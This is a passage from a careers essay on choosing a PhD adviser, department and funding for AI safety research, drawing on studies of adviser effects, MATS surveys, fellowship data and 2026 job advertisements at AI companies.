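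These effects, however, come from the department as a whole and not the adviser alone. The dismissals removed supervisors, but also lecturers and other mathematicians with whom students could discuss their work. Inside Higher Ed reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most, but a measure of average quality can't separate the loss of a student's own supervisor from the loss of others in the department.

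*Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the same dismissals, found that local faculty quality did not affect professors' productivity. The suggested reason is that professors, unlike students, already have a professional network outside their university. A safety researcher starting a PhD today can build one sooner than a student in 1933 could, through conferences and video calls, so her department may matter less.

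Together, the two designs give more support to being among many active researchers than to having one famous adviser. That favours strong departments, but not necessarily prestigious ones. In 1935 Göttingen still had its famous name, but it had lost more than half of the mathematicians it had in 1932. A reputation survey could similarly mislead an applicant if a department's best machine learning professors have recently left.

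### How little the studies measure fit

Among these studies, only Angrist and Diederichs measure shared interests directly, by searching each dissertation for citations of the adviser's work. Students who cited their adviser went on to publish 15% more articles, and 22% more in six leading journals, than otherwise similar students who did not. This is some support for matching on topic, but the students with well-matched topics may simply have been stronger. A comparison of whole cohorts was too imprecise to settle this.

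They also found no sign that students do worse when their adviser has many other students. The warning about busy professors may still hold, because the number of students is a poor measure of the time each one gets. Hilmer and Hilmer (2005) pointed out that some prominent professors may take on many students because they love mentoring, and may give each more time than a colleague with fewer students would. Many economics students also have two or three advisers, so one busy adviser does them less harm. A machine learning student whose experiments keep failing might suffer more if their only adviser is busy.

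None of the studies measured how well adviser and student worked together or how good the advice was. The factors that Angrist and Diederichs measured together explained at most 14% of the variation in how much graduates published. Fit could explain much of the rest, but so could ability and luck. The claim that a well-matched adviser matters more than a top programme is therefore plausible but untested.

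### What to check before accepting an offer

An applicant can judge fit better than an economist with a database can, because she can visit the group and ask. Gleave and Dettmers both recommend talking to the adviser's current students. Their advice and the risks above suggest these questions:

- How often do students meet the adviser, and what does the adviser help with? Dettmers recommends asking about particular tasks, such as feedback on writing, and choosing the ones the applicant is weakest at.
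- Which recent papers do the adviser and the students admire? Dettmers thinks the answers reveal more than asking what good research is, because people answer that with what they think it is supposed to be.
- What happened the last time a result in the group failed to replicate? Gleave warns that some labs brush such failures under the rug.
- How interested is the adviser in AI safety, and how freely can students choose their projects? A professor with little interest in safety may still let a student work on it.
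- Who else in the department could take over as adviser, and would the student's funding continue if she switched?
- Does the adviser expect to move, go on leave or spend more time at a company in the next five years?

The careers of an adviser's former students are easy to look up, but they are weaker evidence of good advising than they seem, because a famous professor may attract people who would have done well anywhere. Talking to those former students, including any who changed adviser or left without a degree, is more useful. They can usually speak more freely than current students, who still need the adviser's reference.

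## Where AI safety groups are and what employers ask for

Some good safety advisers work in less famous departments, so the advice to put the adviser ahead of the department can be useful. Students who bring their own funding still mostly go to famous departments, though. Employers seldom require a PhD, and nobody seems to have measured whether they care where a candidate earned it.

### Safety-focused groups outside the best-known departments

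David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston works on interpretability. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Bau, David*, includes 2025 papers that introduce a method for erasing a concept from a language model, introduce a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and report that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. All three appeared at NeurIPS or ICML, the kind of record 80,000 Hours had in mind in 2017 when it told applicants to look at the research group. One of Bau's PhD students works on reducing the risk of misalignment and has published at both conferences, according to Northeastern University's page *Nikhil Prakash*.

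Bau also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that lets academics run experiments on the internals of large open models. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that university researchers lack computing power and can't look inside the models that matter. The service partly answers this objection, though academics still can't look inside the most advanced commercial models. Times Higher Education's *Top schools in the US for computer science* ranks Northeastern 33rd in the country and 100th in the world, so an applicant who considered only the top 20 would miss this group.

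Scott Niekum's lab at UMass Amherst develops algorithms that infer what people want and enforce safety constraints, for systems ranging from language models to robots. The university also has a graduate course on aligning machine learning systems with human values (Niekum, 2026, *CS 690S*). Niekum doubts that developers can fix every safety problem after building a system, and argues in Future of Life Institute's *Scott Niekum* that research on safer designs has to start now. He moved to Amherst from UT Austin in 2022, so a student who had chosen UT Austin for both its rank and his supervision would have had to give up one of them.

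Daniel Brown, who did his PhD under Niekum at UT Austin, now leads a group at the University of Utah. His grants there include one from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for research on value alignment. He also has larger grants for other subjects, such as surgical robotics. Some professors hire students to work on a specific funded project, so an applicant interested in safety should ask which grant would fund her position.

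These groups show that a student can find a supervisor who publishes good safety research outside the top-20 departments. We can tell much less from them about how their students do afterwards. Brown's career is encouraging, but he trained at UT Austin, which is a top-20 department.

Whether a group counts as an outsider also depends on which ranking is used. Zhijing Jin's lab at the University of Toronto published several safety papers in 2025, including one on reasoning models that take advantage of others' contributions in cooperation games. Toronto never appears in rankings of US departments, and it is outside the world top 10 for AI in the 2026 CSRankings. According to *China’s Tsinghua University named world’s best for AI* (Ngo, 2026), those ten are seven Chinese universities, Carnegie Mellon, Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and South Korea's KAIST. A month earlier, a different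 ranking had put Toronto third in the world for AI (University of Toronto, *U of T ranks third globally in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

That CSRankings top 10 also leaves out Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Someone who used this list to follow the advice about top-10 programmes literally would rule out the university that attracts the most safety students. CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings* counts a paper on safety the same as any other, so it is a reasonable guide to how much AI research a university produces, but a poor one to whether anybody there could supervise a safety thesis.

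### Where safety students cluster

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has paid for PhDs in AI existential safety, meaning research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* names 17 fellows from the classes of 2022 to 2026. One of them is Jin, who appears under Toronto because she is now a professor there. The other 16 are spread over eight universities:

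| University | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Berkeley | 6 |
| Oxford | 3 |
| Stanford | 2 |
| Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, MIT, Washington | 1 each |

Nobody on the list is at Northeastern, UMass Amherst or Utah. The fellowship covered five years of tuition and refunded up to five application fees, so fellows could study almost anywhere they got in. The count therefore reflects where strong applicants wanted to go and where the institute liked to fund them, but doesn't measure where they learned most. With 16 people, a few different decisions would also change the order. Still, a new student at Berkeley will clearly find more colleagues who care about safety than one in Utah.

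An argument from around 2020 depended on how much such colleagues are worth. Ryan Carey, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, listed good universities for safety in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*. He put Berkeley alone at the top, followed by Oxford, Toronto and Stanford. His third tier included Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Imperial College London. A critic objected online that the order seemed off because Carnegie Mellon and MIT are usually considered among the very best for computer science, as is the University of Washington, which Carey had left out.

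Carey replied that he was ranking universities specifically for safety work, and might be biased towards places he knew. Oxford had about ten computer science PhD students interested in safety, a few researchers and scholarships from his institute. Imperial had two students and one professor. He agreed that people who wanted to become professors, or to write a thesis on a topic other than safety, should use an ordinary computer science ranking.

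The critic was still not persuaded, arguing that Carey's count missed people who want AI to benefit society but don't frequent certain web forums. The critic also thought it gave too much weight to like-minded peers and too little to extremely competent ones. The critic advised students to pick the university that is best at their topic, or a strong professor who is a good fit, ideally with a second or third option in the same department. The critic would have students choose by general programme strength only if they don't yet know what they want to study.

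Gleave later pointed out that a PhD doesn't teach students which results matter for safety unless others around them care about it, which supports Carey's view. But Carey's measure goes out of date quickly. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had helped earn Oxford its place, closed in 2024. Gleave and Carey were also mostly arguing about the order of famous universities. If two students and a professor were enough to put Imperial in the third tier, Bau's and Niekum's groups would presumably belong there now.

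MATS pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In its survey of 72 people who had taken part between 2021 and 2023, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Those peers had got through a competitive selection and were also interested in safety, so we can't tell from the survey whether Carey or his critic was right about which matters more.

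### Studying safety without a local safety group

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, put the problem to four PhD students in November 2021. One of them, Pablo Moreno, worked at a university where, he said, nobody really knew about AI safety. He had three suggestions for someone in that position:

- Find a good supervisor first, even one who knows nothing about safety, because this makes a big difference to whether a student burns out.
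- Make sure the supervisor is open to new topics and will let students go to safety camps and conferences, where they can meet other researchers.
- If safety work isn't possible during the PhD, choose a subject that will be useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning or large language models.

Stephen Casper thought applicants worried too much about finding an adviser who works explicitly on safety, and too little about who else is in the lab. He said long-distance collaboration was common, and he had worked on two papers with a co-author he had never met. He also thought that many safety questions overlap with problems other computer scientists already care about, such as biased models or self-driving cars, so a student can often present the same project as safety research or as work on those problems. Lewis Hammond knew several people who planned to move into safety after PhDs on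 other topics.

Rachel Freedman had wanted one of the top US programmes because she knew people were doing safety research there. By 2021, interest had spread enough that she wasn't sure she would need to choose the same way again. She thought a top-four programme was worth the effort only if all the labs a student wanted to join were there. Her department at Berkeley was short of money. It didn't have enough desks for a while, and it had no usable Wi-Fi for most of that semester.

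Three of the four panellists were at MIT, Oxford and Berkeley, so most of the reassurance about less famous universities came from people who hadn't attended one. The panel also included nobody who had tried to work on safety in an isolated department and given up. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is more pessimistic and warns against places without an active AI safety community or AI industry, because researchers far from the people who might use their work tend to choose worse problems.

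Short research programmes now give such students a more formal way to find collaborators. In MATS's survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator there and 54% a mentor or adviser. One had gone back to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. Another said leaving for a while to work on something unrelated had slightly hurt relations with a PhD supervisor, which is a good reason to ask about leave before accepting an offer. The Anthropic Fellows Program is similar, and its mentors include Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the concept-erasure paper with Bau.

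These programmes are hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). A student who joins an isolated department expecting to spend a summer in Berkeley or London should check that the PhD would still be worth doing if she didn't get into one of these programmes.

### Whether research jobs require a PhD

Leading AI companies advertised several safety jobs in 2026 that did not require a PhD. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $315,000 to $340,000 a year and requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The London version, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist*, is worded similarly. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) also requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent, plus three years of experience in software or machine learning.

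Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) sets the same minimum degree for a scientist as for an engineer. Two OpenAI advertisements don't mention degrees. *Researcher, Alignment Science* asks for hands-on experience with large models and the ability to work without close supervision, and accepts maths contests or competitive programming as evidence of problem-solving ability. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to people who have never worked on safety.

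Other posts mention a PhD but accept substitutes. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* asks for "a PhD or equivalent experience in research", while Anthropic wants a master's, a PhD or equivalent experience for a job training models to be more honest and harmless. For a senior staff scientist working on the safety of its Gemini models, DeepMind (2026) asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years in machine learning and at least one publication. Although OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a senior post, it describes degrees as "nice to have but not required" and asks for at least four years of relevant experience and a strong research record.

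The advertisement that best fits the definition of a research lead is for a job outside safety. Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) asks for two years' experience of leading a research agenda, and a PhD or equivalent practical experience. The job board that carried it labels the post as requiring a PhD, but Google's own text does not. Applicants without a PhD may rule themselves out by mistake if they don't read the employer's text.

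So a PhD is generally not a formal requirement at these companies. But an advertisement only gives the minimum, and a company with hundreds of good applicants can hire well above it. "Equivalent experience" may also be hard to get without a PhD, since someone has to pay for the years of research. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* claims that non-profit safety organisations, like AI companies, care about evidence of good work and not about credentials, though it accepts that a doctorate could help with promotion at some of them. This is one person's impression, but it fits with Gleave's preference for the engineering route over a low-ranked PhD.

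A student's funding can restrict her choice of employer more than her degree does. The Future of Life Institute requires its fellows to agree to give half of their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing the fellowship. It has paused applications, with no date for reopening them.

### How common PhDs are among safety researchers

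MATS publishes some of the few figures on the degrees of people who go into safety work. Of the 72 alumni who answered its 2024 survey, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In the same survey, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

MATS didn't break down the jobs by degree, but the totals give a minimum share for people without a PhD. Even if every respondent with a PhD was among the 49% who had a job or internship, about three in five of that group (29% of all respondents) had no PhD. Some of them may have been partway through one. Only 46% of alumni answered, and those with good news were probably more likely to.

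MATS later reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. MATS selects people who are already promising and committed, so many of them might have found such work anyway.

None of this evidence is about research leads, for whom career guides most often recommend a PhD. A 2024 survey covered people who had just entered the field, so most of them were probably contributors. Rogers-Smith had the impression that most leads have a PhD, but allowed for exceptions. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* mentions two people without a graduate degree, the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic. These examples show that someone can lead a major team without a PhD, but not how likely that is. PhDs could be common among leads because they train people well, or because young researchers until recently had few other ways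 to get several years of funding.

### Whether employers care about the programme's rank

OpenAI's four advertisements don't ask for a degree from any particular kind of university, and neither do Anthropic's for alignment science or Google's for safety engineers. Recruiters could still prefer applicants from universities such as Stanford, but no available data show whether they do.

The nearest evidence again comes from MATS's study of its own admissions, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the people they worked with. It covered 179 people in three cohorts and tested features including level of education, but not which university an applicant had attended. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Together, the features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort and 34%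 in another.

Level of education might matter more than this suggests, because everyone in the sample had already won a place. That could hide some of a PhD's value, just as studying only people with faculty jobs can hide the value of a top programme.

MATS (2026) found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts, and that references from AI safety organisations were the most informative for predicting who would be selected. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had contributed to their careers, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

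A top programme could therefore help someone get a safety job even if no employer looks at rankings, because its students have more opportunities to write good papers and meet people whose references employers value. A well-connected group elsewhere can offer many of the same opportunities. Bau's *Publications*, for example, lists a paper co-authored with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, and Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic.

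To find out whether rank matters beyond that, someone would have to compare how often applicants with similar papers and references, but PhDs from programmes of different rank, got interviews. Large employers probably have the records to do this, and MATS could try a version of it with the thousands of applications it has received.
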